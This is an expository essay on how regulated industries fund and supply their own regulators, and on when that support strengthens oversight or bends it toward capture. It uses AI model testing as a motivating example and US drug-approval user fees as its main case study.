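# When regulated industries build the capacity of their own regulators

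## Why regulators depend on the firms they regulate

A regulator is a public body that checks whether the firms in an industry follow rules meant to protect the public. This work requires money, trained people, equipment and information about what the firms are doing, and in many industries the firms supply much of this. In the United States, drug companies help pay for the review of their own drugs, national banks pay the agency that examines them, and aircraft manufacturers employ some of the people who check aircraft designs on the government's behalf. Such arrangements can give a regulator resources it would otherwise lack, but they can also leave it dependent on the firms it oversees to keep operating.

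AI is a recent and rather extreme case. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI, gets $10 million a year according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. Either amount is small for staff who have to judge the products of companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

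The companies also hold most of what a regulator's staff would need to judge them. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, able to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Few companies can build one, because it takes huge amounts of computing power and energy, which are both scarce (Caputo, 2025). The European Union's AI Act uses computing power as a trigger for legal coverage, with a threshold of 10^25 (ten million billion billion) arithmetic operations. A company that has trained such a model decides who may see it before release, and it employs many of the people who understand how it works.

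CAISSI is a government evaluation institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, usually without the power to block them. A dangerous capability might be skill at breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Safeguards are the measures a developer builds in so that the model refuses to help with such things. Testers set the model tasks, try to get round the safeguards, and report what they found. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact within the government. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

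ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Anyone can buy a car, so the agency doesn't need the manufacturer's goodwill to test one. But an institute that wants to test an unreleased AI model has to ask the company for it.

### What a regulator needs

Regulatory capacity is the money, staff, knowledge, equipment and access a regulator needs to find problems and act on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged version of the US AI centre. It estimates that this would take $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, with secure computing facilities and specialist staff among the main needs. Even the low estimate of the annual running cost is more than six times what the existing centre gets.

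A regulator can have a decent budget and still not know enough about the technology it regulates. When the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed regulators of industries such as energy, many reported trouble hiring well-qualified people for certain posts. More than a quarter needed the government's approval to hire anyone new.

Capacity support is anything a regulated firm supplies, voluntarily or because the law requires it, that adds to its regulator's capacity. Examples include statutory fees and engineers on loan. The term excludes lobbying and campaign donations, which may influence a regulator but don't help it find anything. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISSI exists to test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. That money would come from taxpayers, so it isn't capacity support, but a firm evidently can want a stronger examiner. Perhaps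 OpenAI wants credible tests that reassure its customers, or perhaps it prefers an institute without the power to block to a regulator that has it.

### Capture, cooperation and plain inability

The usual worry about this dependence is regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Under this definition, a rule that benefits an industry isn't enough to show capture, because the benefit could come from a mistake, coincidence, slow drift inside a bureaucracy, or a rule that serves the public and also suits the firms.

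Anyone who alleges capture needs a falsifiable account of the public interest. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking to the statutes for one. They must also show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry pursued the shift effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Few accusations of regulatory capture are proven. For decades, scholars have cited as proof an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general. Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' federal regulator. He thought the commission would grow more sympathetic to the railroads with age, and that the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter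 is one interested observer's prediction. It doesn't show that the commission went on to behave as Olney hoped.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under what they call weak capture, special interests reduce the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing the agency. They suspect some weak capture is fairly common. This matters for capacity support because a regulator that somewhat favours the industry but can inspect it might still protect people better than an impartial one that can't inspect anything.

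The requirement of intent is the most debatable part of the definition, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it may lead them to miss real cases. Suppose a regulator's staff work beside a firm's engineers for years and come to see risks as the engineers do, although nobody at the firm planned it. Oversight has weakened, but the definition doesn't count this as capture. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief on AI regulators, uses a broader idea that includes "cultural capture", in which officials come to see industry people as part of their own group, defer to their status, or grow loyal to them through long acquaintance. When judging capacity support, it seems better to ask how oversight changed and to leave open whether the word "capture" fits.

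Close contact between regulators and firms is not a reliable sign of capture. Reiss (2014) argues that using that label for a close relationship condemns it from the start and hides its possible benefits. In ordinary cooperation, a firm explains how its product works, which helps officials ask better questions, and the officials still decide in the public interest. Under capture, their decisions favor the industry, but an outsider may find the difference hard to see. In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) observe that the conditions that allow cooperation to develop often encourage capture and corruption too. The standard remedies are to limit officials' discretion, have one agency cover several industries, and rotate staff, but all of these hinder cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite even conclude that some forms of capture are desirable, though they describe their argument as purely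 theoretical.

A regulator may also fail because it can't do the job. Shapiro's *Old and New Capture* contrasts officials who have come to side with the industry, perhaps because they hope to work there later, with officials who want to act but can't. The second group lacks money and has to satisfy dozens of procedural requirements added over the past few decades, so a significant new rule in the United States typically takes four to eight years or longer. Shapiro calls both situations capture, but under Carpenter and Moss's definition the second would count only if the industry had worked to bring it about. "Unwilling" and "unable" are probably clearer terms for the two situations.

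Regulators who are unwilling to act and those who are unable to act require different remedies. Conflict-of-interest rules, more transparency and limits on moving between agency and industry address unwillingness. Officials who are unable to act need fewer procedures and bigger budgets. Capacity support is meant to help this second group, but the fear is that it will make them unwilling to act.

### The channels

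Support reaches regulators in six main ways.

- Fees and levies: firms pay, the regulator gets an income that doesn't hang wholly on taxes, and the firms may get faster service or a say in how the regulator spends it.
- Staff: a firm lends one of its people, who brings current knowledge that the regulator could not easily hire, and who may go back to the firm knowing how the regulator works from the inside.
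- Training: people from the industry teach officials how the technology works, and the officials may come away seeing its risks much as the industry does.
- Delegated checks: a manufacturer's own employees inspect on the regulator's behalf, which allows far more inspection than public staff could manage and gives the manufacturer speed, and perhaps a hold over the findings.
- Test facilities: a firm pays for a laboratory, the regulator gets equipment and specialists beyond its budget, and the firm may get permission to sell along with some control over what the laboratory examines.
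- Access to the product: a firm opens up a product or its data, officials see what outsiders can't, and the firm may get free testing, public reassurance and the power to set limits on the inquiry.

Funding is the best-documented way in which regulators depend on the firms they regulate. A user fee is a charge a firm pays the regulator for a service, such as reviewing an application. A levy is a compulsory charge spread over all firms in an industry to pay for its regulator. *Federal User Fees* (2015), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, calls both "regulatory user fees", and some of the charges it covers bring in more than $1 billion a year. The Environmental Protection Agency's charge for reviewing a new pesticide is a user fee in the narrow sense. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects both kinds, billing licence holders for particular services and charging them an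 annual fee to recover part of its budget.

Industries commonly fund their own regulators. The OECD's *Financial resources* reports a 2021 survey of 57 economic regulators, of which half were funded by fees alone, 28 per cent by the national budget alone, and 22 per cent by a mixture. Most of those that charged fees collected a periodic levy based on firms' revenue or level of activity. Only 19 per cent charged for a specific act, such as processing a licence application.

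Tax funding also carries risks. Regulators funded from the national budget told the OECD they worried that governments would move their money elsewhere, while fee-funded ones worried about a downturn in the industry. The OECD also considers regulators vulnerable to improper outside pressure when their budgets are decided, especially if this happens every year, as it does for 90 per cent of them. Fees don't always protect a regulator from political control. GAO notes that in some cases a US agency can spend the fees it has collected only if Congress appropriates them.

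Some industries pay for a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms. FINRA's *2025 Industry Snapshot* (2025) describes it as a private, non-profit membership body that runs on member fees, has both industry and public governors on its board, and works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA also pays transaction fees to the SEC, so it helps to fund the agency that supervises it.

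Regulators and firms can lend each other staff through secondments, temporary postings in which a person works for one while keeping a job, and sometimes a salary, at the other. Unlike someone who has changed employers for good, a person on secondment expects to go back.

### Compulsory or voluntary, general or firm-specific

Two differences between kinds of support apply to all six channels. The first is whether the firm can choose to stop providing it. A firm can't stop paying a fee set by law because it disliked a finding, but it can withdraw engineers or access to its systems if it provided them as a favour, and officials know this without being told. This distinction is weaker in practice than in law. The OECD reports that when Albanian water utilities fail to pay their compulsory fees, the regulator first meets their managers to agree payment terms and goes to court only if that fails.

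Support also differs in whether it is general or tied to one firm. A levy on a hundred banks gives each bank little influence over the supervisor. A fee for reviewing one company's application, or an engineer on loan from that company, ties the support to a decision about that company. This distinction weakens as the number of firms in an industry falls. If four companies share a levy equally, each provides a quarter of the regulator's income. Von Knebel considers the risk of capture particularly acute in AI because a few frontier developers hold so much of the market.

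The nuclear commission's annual fee is compulsory and general, while its charges for particular services are compulsory and specific. An industry association's course that is open to any official is voluntary and general. A company that lets an evaluation institute test its unreleased model provides something voluntary and specific. This combination appears to leave the firm with the most leverage, and it describes most of what AI companies now give their government testers.

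Whether capacity support strengthens oversight, so that a regulator finds more problems and acts on them, or weakens it depends on what the regulator would have had instead. Taxpayers could replace industry money fairly easily, since regulators' budgets are, as Shapiro notes, a small fraction of federal spending. Knowledge that exists only inside the firms is harder to replace, and the alternative to voluntary access to an unreleased product is a law that compels it. Older industries offer long experience with most of the channels, though it may not carry over in full. *Regulatory Capacity*, a study of how public bodies get expertise on new technologies, cautions that early twentieth-century examples may be out of date because technology now changes so fast and support for expertise in government has declined so far.

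## How support can strengthen oversight and how it can bend it

Scholars have proposed several accounts of how industries influence their regulators, and each leads to different expectations about capacity support. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can tax, forbid and compel, and an industry can use those powers to raise its profits. Stigler thought industries usually prefer protection from competitors to cash, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would claim a share of it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, licensed American airlines and had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

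In Stigler's account, an industry gives political parties votes and resources such as campaign contributions in return for such favours. Most voters don't resist, because each loses little and would have to spend time finding out about it. His evidence was mixed. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, which competed with railroads on short journeys. The limits were looser where farms had more trucks, rail journeys were longer and roads were better, which fits his theory. Stigler also looked at when states began to license eleven occupations, but more than half of those statistical relationships were too weak to count as evidence, and he called the results "not robust".

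The theory implies that firms will support a regulator only if they expect to gain more than they spend, but they may gain from a strict one. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute version of the theory, in which some regulation improves health or safety but can still reduce competition. Large, established drug companies are far better able than small ones to bear the cost of proving that a medicine works, and the banking rules that followed the 2007–2009 financial crisis drove many smaller banks out of business. So when a large company offers to help pay for demanding tests, it may want safer products, fewer rivals, or both.

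Stigler thought criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railroads was as pointless as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. To get a different commission, reformers would have to change its political support and reward commissioners "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". A levy that firms must pay whatever the regulator decides comes fairly close to this, but help that a firm can withdraw does not.

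Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although it became the standard reference for the idea. Stigler also wanted researchers to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it, but this method has held up less well. Carpenter and Moss, citing the economist Roger Noll, object that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

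### An agency that can hide what it learns

Stigler says little about what goes on inside a regulatory agency. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988 working paper, published in a journal in 1991) puts the agency at the centre of a mathematical model. In the model, the agency investigates a monopoly, and Congress relies on the agency for information when it sets the terms on which the monopoly operates.

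The firm makes a quantity q at a total cost of (β − e)q, where β measures how expensive its technology is and e is the effort its managers put into cutting costs. β is either low (an efficient firm) or high (an inefficient one). Congress sees the total cost but can't tell how much of it comes from technology and how much from slack management. It covers the firm's costs and adds a payment to compensate the managers for their effort, which they dislike. The money value of that dislike is ψ(e).

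An efficient firm can exploit this by passing itself off as inefficient. If its technology is cheaper by Δβ, its managers can reach the inefficient firm's costs with Δβ less effort and still collect the full payment. Their gain is

Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ),

where e is the effort Congress asks of an inefficient firm. Economists call such a gain an informational rent, meaning profit that a firm earns only because it knows something others don't.

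The agency might take this rent away. With probability p it obtains proof of which technology the firm has, and otherwise it learns nothing. It can hide proof but can't forge it. If the proof shows that the firm is efficient, the agency can either pass it on to Congress, which eliminates the rent, or claim that it found nothing. An inefficient firm has no rent to protect, so it doesn't care what the agency reports.

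The most a firm would pay for silence is therefore Φ(e), the rent it stands to lose. The officials gain less than that, because favours are a wasteful way to pay people. A bribe may lead to prosecution, and officials may prefer cash to expensive dinners or feel uneasy about betraying the public. Laffont and Tirole assume that a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ), so the agency can gain at most Φ(e)/(1 + λ) by keeping quiet. To prevent the deal, Congress has to pay the agency at least that much more for damaging proof than for an empty report. In a made-up example, if silence is worth $10 million to the firm and each dollar's worth of favour costs it two dollars, the reward for reporting must be at least $5 million.

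Because taxes fund that reward, Congress also has a reason to reduce the rent an efficient firm could hide. It does so by requiring less effort from an inefficient firm, which raises production costs and consumer prices. No one pays bribes in the resulting equilibrium, but the public still pays for the precautions against them. The absence of visible corruption is therefore weak evidence that an industry's influence costs the public nothing.

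Bribes are the least common of the favours that Laffont and Tirole discuss. Others are the hope of a later job with the firm, friendship, pressure through elected politicians, and a firm's willingness to hold back public criticism of the agency. They quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who warned that an officer too strict with military contractors might damage his chances of a second career.

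Capacity support could change both p and λ in this model. Laffont and Tirole treat p, the agency's chance of learning the truth, as depending entirely on its budget for investigation, so more money should produce more proof, whoever provides it. But support may also lower λ. Officials can accept a new laboratory or a few engineers on loan legally and with a clear conscience, so more of what the firm spends turns into something they value. A lower λ always leaves society worse off in the model. Laffont and Tirole don't consider a firm that funds the agency's investigations. If such a firm could stop paying, continued funding would be another favour it could offer in return for silence.

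The model assumes that Congress wants only what is best for society, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification, and Carpenter and Moss complain that such models lack empirical tests. Still, the model gives reason to doubt that public-interest groups automatically act as a check on firms. When pollution rises with output, environmentalists may also gain from the agency's silence, because a less informed Congress orders less production.

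### Weakness as a route to influence

In Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency that learns nothing reports nothing. In practice, it still has to make decisions and will probably ask the industry for advice. In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, McCarty (2013) examines this problem in the context of the financial crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up large banks, while opponents of intervention thought this would be futile or harmful. The approach that prevailed left the industry's basic structure alone and gave agencies more capacity and power to monitor it.

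McCarty argues that low capacity can by itself lead an agency to follow the industry it regulates. In a complex industry, the firms hold most of the knowledge about what a rule would do. Officials can't easily build their own expertise, so they learn mainly by watching how the firms regulate themselves. As the subject gets more complex, their decisions move closer to what the firms would have chosen. This can happen even when the officials are honest and nobody offers them a favour. If McCarty is right, a legislature that can't make the agency more capable may have to choose between an agency that follows the industry and no regulation at all.

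The strongest case for capacity support is that in a complex industry, a regulator that refuses help may already be leaning towards the firms. Critics of industry help tend to assume that such a regulator would be independent. A good deal depends on the form the help takes. Officials who learn from a company how to run a test themselves need the company less the next time. If the company just hands them finished test results, they need it as much as before and have only its word for what the results mean.

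Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, builds a similar distinction into a formal model. Some industry influence is pure rent-seeking, which moves policy towards the industry and produces nothing useful. Supplying information also moves policy towards the industry, but it can improve the regulation. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, adds that the hope of benefiting from influence gives firms a reason to produce costly information. A regulator that shuts them out may follow the public's wishes more closely but know less about how to achieve them.

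Another option is to make the industry easier to understand. *Structural Reform as Antidote to Complexity Capture* (Weber, 2012) recommends restructuring the industry when regulators depend on it for information about products too complex for them to judge alone. That would reduce the need for support, though it may be a lot to ask when the complexity also makes the product useful.

### Influence without a deal

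So far we have assumed that officials are rational and want money, a quiet life or good policy. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that an industry can also benefit from regulators' ordinary human weaknesses, without offering anyone anything. Officials more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group (identity), people they look up to (status), and people in their social circle (relationships).

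Part of Kwak's evidence for the role of identity comes from experiments in which participants, sorted into groups on trivial grounds, gave more money to members of their own group. He also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new American consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the agency that regulated the institution.

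Kwak illustrates the effect of status with an experiment in which some participants were named "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random. Other players offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak thinks status similarly helped banks when regulators considered using statistical models to decide how much capital a bank must hold against losses. The old rule treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as a commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. Officials who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose between that rule and a new theory backed by famous economists.

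Relationships influence people because people want those they see often to think well of them. In one study, supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of the colleagues who sat behind and could watch them, but only if they often shared shifts. Financial firms have far more opportunities than consumer groups to form such relationships with officials. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, head of the US derivatives regulator, guessed that more than 90 per cent of 475 meetings held over five months had been with larger institutions or corporations.

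None of these experiments studied regulators making real decisions, and Kwak accepts that cultural capture will usually be impossible to prove. Kwak conceded this again in a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), because regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and nobody collects data on whose children go to school together. Still, the idea is plausible, and rules against bribery would not stop this kind of influence.

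Kwak expects this influence to be strongest when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to study it, because people who can't judge an argument rely on whether they trust the person making it. Capacity support can therefore weaken the influence or strengthen it. Officials who know more rely less on trust, but those who learn from industry staff also spend a lot of time with them and may come to trust them more. Money and equipment should carry less of this risk than borrowed staff or industry-taught courses, but people are often the best way to pass on knowledge.

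### What a charge of capture must show

Carpenter and Moss would hold cultural capture to the same standard as any other kind of capture, so an accuser has to show that the industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest. Showing a motive isn't enough, and they quote a character in a P. D. James novel who observes that every death would be suspicious if one looked only at motive.

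Even defining the public interest can be hard. Kwak discusses Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the lawsuit, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. This meant that the fees were subject only to the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business. Citibank won in the Supreme Court. The rule looks like a favour to the bank, but one can argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee rules makes credit cheaper for everyone. Even Stigler's airline example may not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. They consider it probably the closest any American case has come, but find that proof of the industry's part in it "remains elusive".

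Stigler worried mostly about regulation that keeps competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think much of the recent concern is about what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened so that regulation costs them less. Capacity support could contribute to either, but corrosive capture is the more obvious danger when firms give regulators the means to inspect their products.

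To judge whether industry support has helped a regulator, one has to compare the regulator with and without that support. The distinction between weak and strong capture depends on a different comparison, whether the public would be better off without the regulation. A regulator that depends on industry engineers may be much better than no regulator and still worse than the same regulator without them.

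### Detection times action

The effectiveness of oversight can be modelled as the chance that a regulator detects a fault multiplied by the chance that it acts on a detected fault. In an invented example, a regulator without support detects 30 per cent of faults and acts on 90 per cent of those, so it deals with 27 per cent of all faults. Support from the industry then doubles its detection rate to 60 per cent.

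| Situation | Chance of detecting | Chance of acting | Effective oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Support, officials as willing as before | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Support, officials less willing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Support, officials half as willing | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Support withdrawn after the regulator's own skills lapsed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Oversight improves as long as the chance of acting stays above 0.45, because 0.6 × 0.45 equals the original 0.27. Officials could therefore become much more lenient and the public would still be better off. Neither greater leniency nor a doubling in the faults a regulator reports finding is enough on its own to show whether support made oversight better or worse.

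The result changes if the firm can withdraw its help. The regulator may have let some of its own skills lapse while it had support, so that its chance of detection without support is now 0.2, lower than at the start. Even if its officials go back to acting on 90 per cent of what they find, oversight falls to 0.18. If they acted on 60 per cent while they had support, oversight is 0.36 in years with support and 0.18 in years without. The average exceeds the original 0.27 only if the firm helps in more than half of the years.

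A firm's threat to withdraw support can matter even if the firm never carries it out. Suppose the firm tolerates action on ordinary faults, of which one arises each year, but would end its support over one particularly expensive finding. With support and fully willing officials, the regulator deals with an average of 0.54 ordinary faults a year, against 0.27 without support if its own skills have stayed intact. Acting on the expensive finding therefore means dealing with 0.27 fewer ordinary faults a year, or slightly more than one over four years. An official who counted all faults equally and expected the support to last that long would let the expensive one go, even if they had accepted no favour and wanted only to protect the public. The case for silence weakens as the expensive fault gets more harmful. If it did as much harm as five ordinary ones, the support would have to last more than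 eighteen years to justify silence. The firm can't make this threat when the law compels it to provide the support.

The calculation leaves out at least one complication, which is that officials who would rather not act may also look less hard for problems. If so, support would raise detection by less than its suppliers promise.

### Telling the accounts apart

Researchers can't directly observe the chance that a regulator will act, but the theories imply different patterns in what regulators do. If officials exchange leniency for favours, larger payers should get milder treatment than smaller ones for similar faults, especially when the payments are voluntary. Under cultural capture, leniency should increase with contact, so a firm that pays little but has its engineers in the regulator's offices every week might get the mildest treatment. If McCarty is right, mistakes in the industry's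 favour should be most common with the most complex products, whoever pays, and should become rarer as the regulator gains its own expertise. Large payers may also have better safety departments and so deserve milder treatment, which complicates comparisons between firms.

The timing of leniency gives further clues to its cause. An official who hopes for a job might become gentler shortly before moving, mainly towards the future employer, whereas one who has absorbed the industry's outlook should show no sudden change. Deadlines are harder to interpret. If a regulator has promised firms faster decisions in return for fees, and products approved just before the deadline later turn out to have more faults, the officials may have been rushed rather than biased, and so less likely to detect faults but no less willing to act on them. Leniency can also follow an election in which voters have chosen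 a government that wants lighter enforcement. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation approved by voters is less likely to count as capture than deregulation that a regulator starts by itself.

Comparing inspectors' drafts with the agency's final reports is probably the most revealing test. If the agency is hiding evidence, as in Laffont and Tirole's model, a serious finding will appear in the drafts but be softened or missing in the final report. If the inspectors have come to see risks as the industry does, the drafts will already be mild. If the regulator simply lacks capacity, its inspectors will miss the problem, although an outside expert with the same access might find it. Drafts are rarely public, so researchers often have to rely on published decisions, where these three situations can look the same.

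## Drug approval: agencies paid by the companies whose products they review

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The company runs the clinical trials, and FDA scientists spend months checking the results. Taxpayers used to pay for this review, but since 1992 companies have paid a growing share. Researchers can also track what happens to the drugs after the review, which probably makes drug approval the best place to look for effects of industry money on a regulator's decisions.

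### A trade of money for deadlines

By the late 1980s the FDA had more applications than its reviewers could handle. American Action Forum's *Primer*, a think tank's guide to the fees drug companies pay the FDA, blames a budget that Congress set year by year, which made it hard to hire and train people as applications grew in number and complexity. Delays varied so much between FDA divisions that companies struggled to plan launches. The average review in 1992 took more than 29 months, and 70 per cent of new medicines were approved abroad first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter in which the business lobby argues for keeping the fees.

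Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), companies pay fees that the FDA spends on reviewing drugs, and in return the FDA promises to reach decisions by set dates. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the fees for the year to September 2027. An application that needs clinical data costs $4,600,753, and one that doesn't costs half as much. A company also owes $416,857 a year for each approved prescription product, up to five per application. Drugs for rare diseases (orphan drugs) are exempt from the application fee, and a small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first drug.

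A company owes the application fee when it submits its application, whatever the FDA decides. It gets 75 per cent back if the FDA refuses to accept the application for review, or if the company withdraws it before the FDA accepts it. If the company withdraws later, the FDA may choose to give a refund, but only if reviewers haven't yet done substantial work. Rejection brings no refund, but the company can usually resubmit the drug without paying again, so a rejection can leave the FDA with a second review to do for no extra fee.

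Approving more drugs doesn't increase the FDA's income much either. The annual charge on approved products supplies four-fifths of the fee revenue, which is now about $1.5 billion a year, and fees for particular decisions supply the rest. The annual charge is $416,857 per product, but one more approved product mostly just lowers the bill for each of the others slightly, because the FDA first calculates the total it may collect under a formula in the law and then divides it among the companies that have to pay. The annual charge therefore works much like a levy.

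The FDA as a whole still depends on the industry for funding. *From FDA to MHRA* (Demasi, 2022), an investigation for the medical journal *The BMJ*, reported that companies paid for 65 per cent of the agency's work on human drugs. *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983–2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020) estimated that company fees covered a larger share, about 80 per cent, of the salaries of the staff who review new drugs.

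In return, the FDA aims to decide on 90 per cent of applications for new drugs within a fixed period. Reviewers get ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one, which is for a drug that could significantly improve on existing treatments. These periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the deadlines fall about twelve and eight months after submission. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce puts today's median approval times at twelve and eight months, which suggests that many approvals arrive close to the deadline.

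The FDA can meet a deadline by turning a drug down with a "complete response letter", which lists the problems the company would have to fix. Companies pay most of the reviewers' salaries but evidently don't always get the decisions they want, since the Chamber complains that the FDA sends too many of these letters about drugs it eventually approves.

### A floor under public funding

Congress wanted the fees to add to taxpayers' money, not replace it, so the act contains two conditions, which officials call triggers. The FDA may collect fees only if Congress gives the agency a minimum amount of public money. It may spend them only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on reviewing drugs. The FDA calculates both minimums by adjusting 1997 figures for inflation.

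A floor like this protects the amount of public money but not its share of the budget, so a regulator can come to depend mainly on industry money without breaching it. Suppose taxpayers and companies each pay $100 million for drug review, and the budget then doubles, with companies paying for the whole increase. Taxpayers still pay $100 million, so the FDA still meets the condition, but the public share has fallen from half to a quarter.

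Companies that pay for their regulator may want taxpayers to keep paying too. In late 2025, the industry defended the spending condition in discussions with the FDA. The agency wanted the 15 per cent margin that already applies to biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines, according to the FDA (2025) minutes of a November meeting. It had argued that more flexibility might help when its budget was uncertain. The industry refused because a looser condition could leave companies paying an even greater share, according to the FDA (2025) minutes of a December meeting.

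The floor is meant to stop industry money from displacing public money, but it can also take public money from the FDA's other work. In 2025 the House of Representatives proposed a budget for the agency that met the condition on Congress. But FDA employees told the trade publication Pink Sheet that they might have to cut programmes that no company pays fees for, to keep enough public money in drug review (*US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers With House FY 2026*).

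### Renegotiating every five years

The act expires every five years unless Congress renews it. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets out the agency's deadlines and what else it will do with the money. Two trade associations, PhRMA and BIO, lead the negotiations for the companies. The industry's team in the recent finance talks also included people from Eli Lilly, Bayer, Vertex and Alkermes.

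By law, the FDA must consult patient and consumer groups at least monthly during the talks and publish minutes of its meetings with industry. FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists 57 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and 8 January 2026, most of them in specialist subgroups, and three meetings with patients, consumer groups and other outsiders over roughly the same period. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, objected that the industry talks control the process and exclude everyone else. It wants Congress to cut the fees as close to zero as possible.

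Some of the bargaining was about Sentinel, the FDA system that searches health records for signs that drugs already on sale are causing harm. The industry proposed letting some commitments in the current agreement lapse, including the money for Sentinel. The companies said they wanted to curb the programme's growth and keep it sustainable, though the proposal might look like an attempt at corrosive capture, in which firms get oversight weakened. The proposed agreement keeps Sentinel going, according to *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

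The FDA also wanted to charge for some drugs that were exempt from the application fee when they entered the market as orphan drugs and were later approved for common diseases. It called the exemption a loophole. The industry replied that Congress had designed the law this way to encourage research on rare diseases, according to the minutes of another December meeting (FDA, 2025). Under the proposed agreement, a company would pay half the full application fee when it first seeks approval for a common disease. The FDA got at least part of what it wanted on both points. The minutes wouldn't show any proposals that its staff held back because they expected the industry to refuse.

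At an April 2026 meeting, outsiders complained that the FDA was leaving independent researchers out of its technical meetings with industry about Sentinel. They also objected that the agreement had no measures of public health, so the FDA would keep reporting whether it met its deadlines but not whether the fees led to faster and safer drugs (FDA 2026 minutes).

Negotiations ended in May 2026, and in August the FDA published the proposed letter, which covers October 2027 to September 2032. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, called it the first deal in thirty years that was shorter and cheaper and involved less hiring than the one before. An accompanying plan, which Congress would have to put into law, would halve the application fee for companies that carry out an early-stage trial in the United States. According to *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, a summary by the law firm Akin, the FDA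 has to send its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. Its power to collect the fees ends on 30 September 2027.

Individual companies can't stop paying user fees, but Congress must renew the fee program every five years, and the industry's support makes renewal much easier. *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes a senior official who doubted that November's congressional elections would affect renewal. But delays can frighten staff. In 2022 Congress took so long that the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, warned employees that the reserves would last only about five weeks after the deadline, RAPS reported at the time. The agency was considering when it would have to start sending notices to people whose jobs depended on the fees.

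Even a secure income doesn't guarantee a full staff. In the November 2025 talks, the FDA acknowledged vacancies among its reviewers and said rebuilding would take time. The formula that normally funds extra posts would probably add none until the agency had filled its existing ones.

### How much faster reviews became, and why

Reviews got much faster. *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (GAO, 2002) found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Some of this drop might have happened anyway, since approval times were already falling before the act. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) accounted for that trend and still found that approval times fell faster after the act.

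The extra money sped up reviews mainly by paying for more staff. Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003) found in *Approval Times for New Drugs* that the number of staff influenced review times more than the source of their funding. Taxpayer money could presumably have bought most of the same speed if Congress had been willing to spend it.

The deadlines alone would have achieved little. American law had required the FDA to decide on applications within 180 days since 1962, and the agency routinely missed this limit. After 1992 it had more reviewers and a reason to be punctual, because it would soon have to ask for the fees again.

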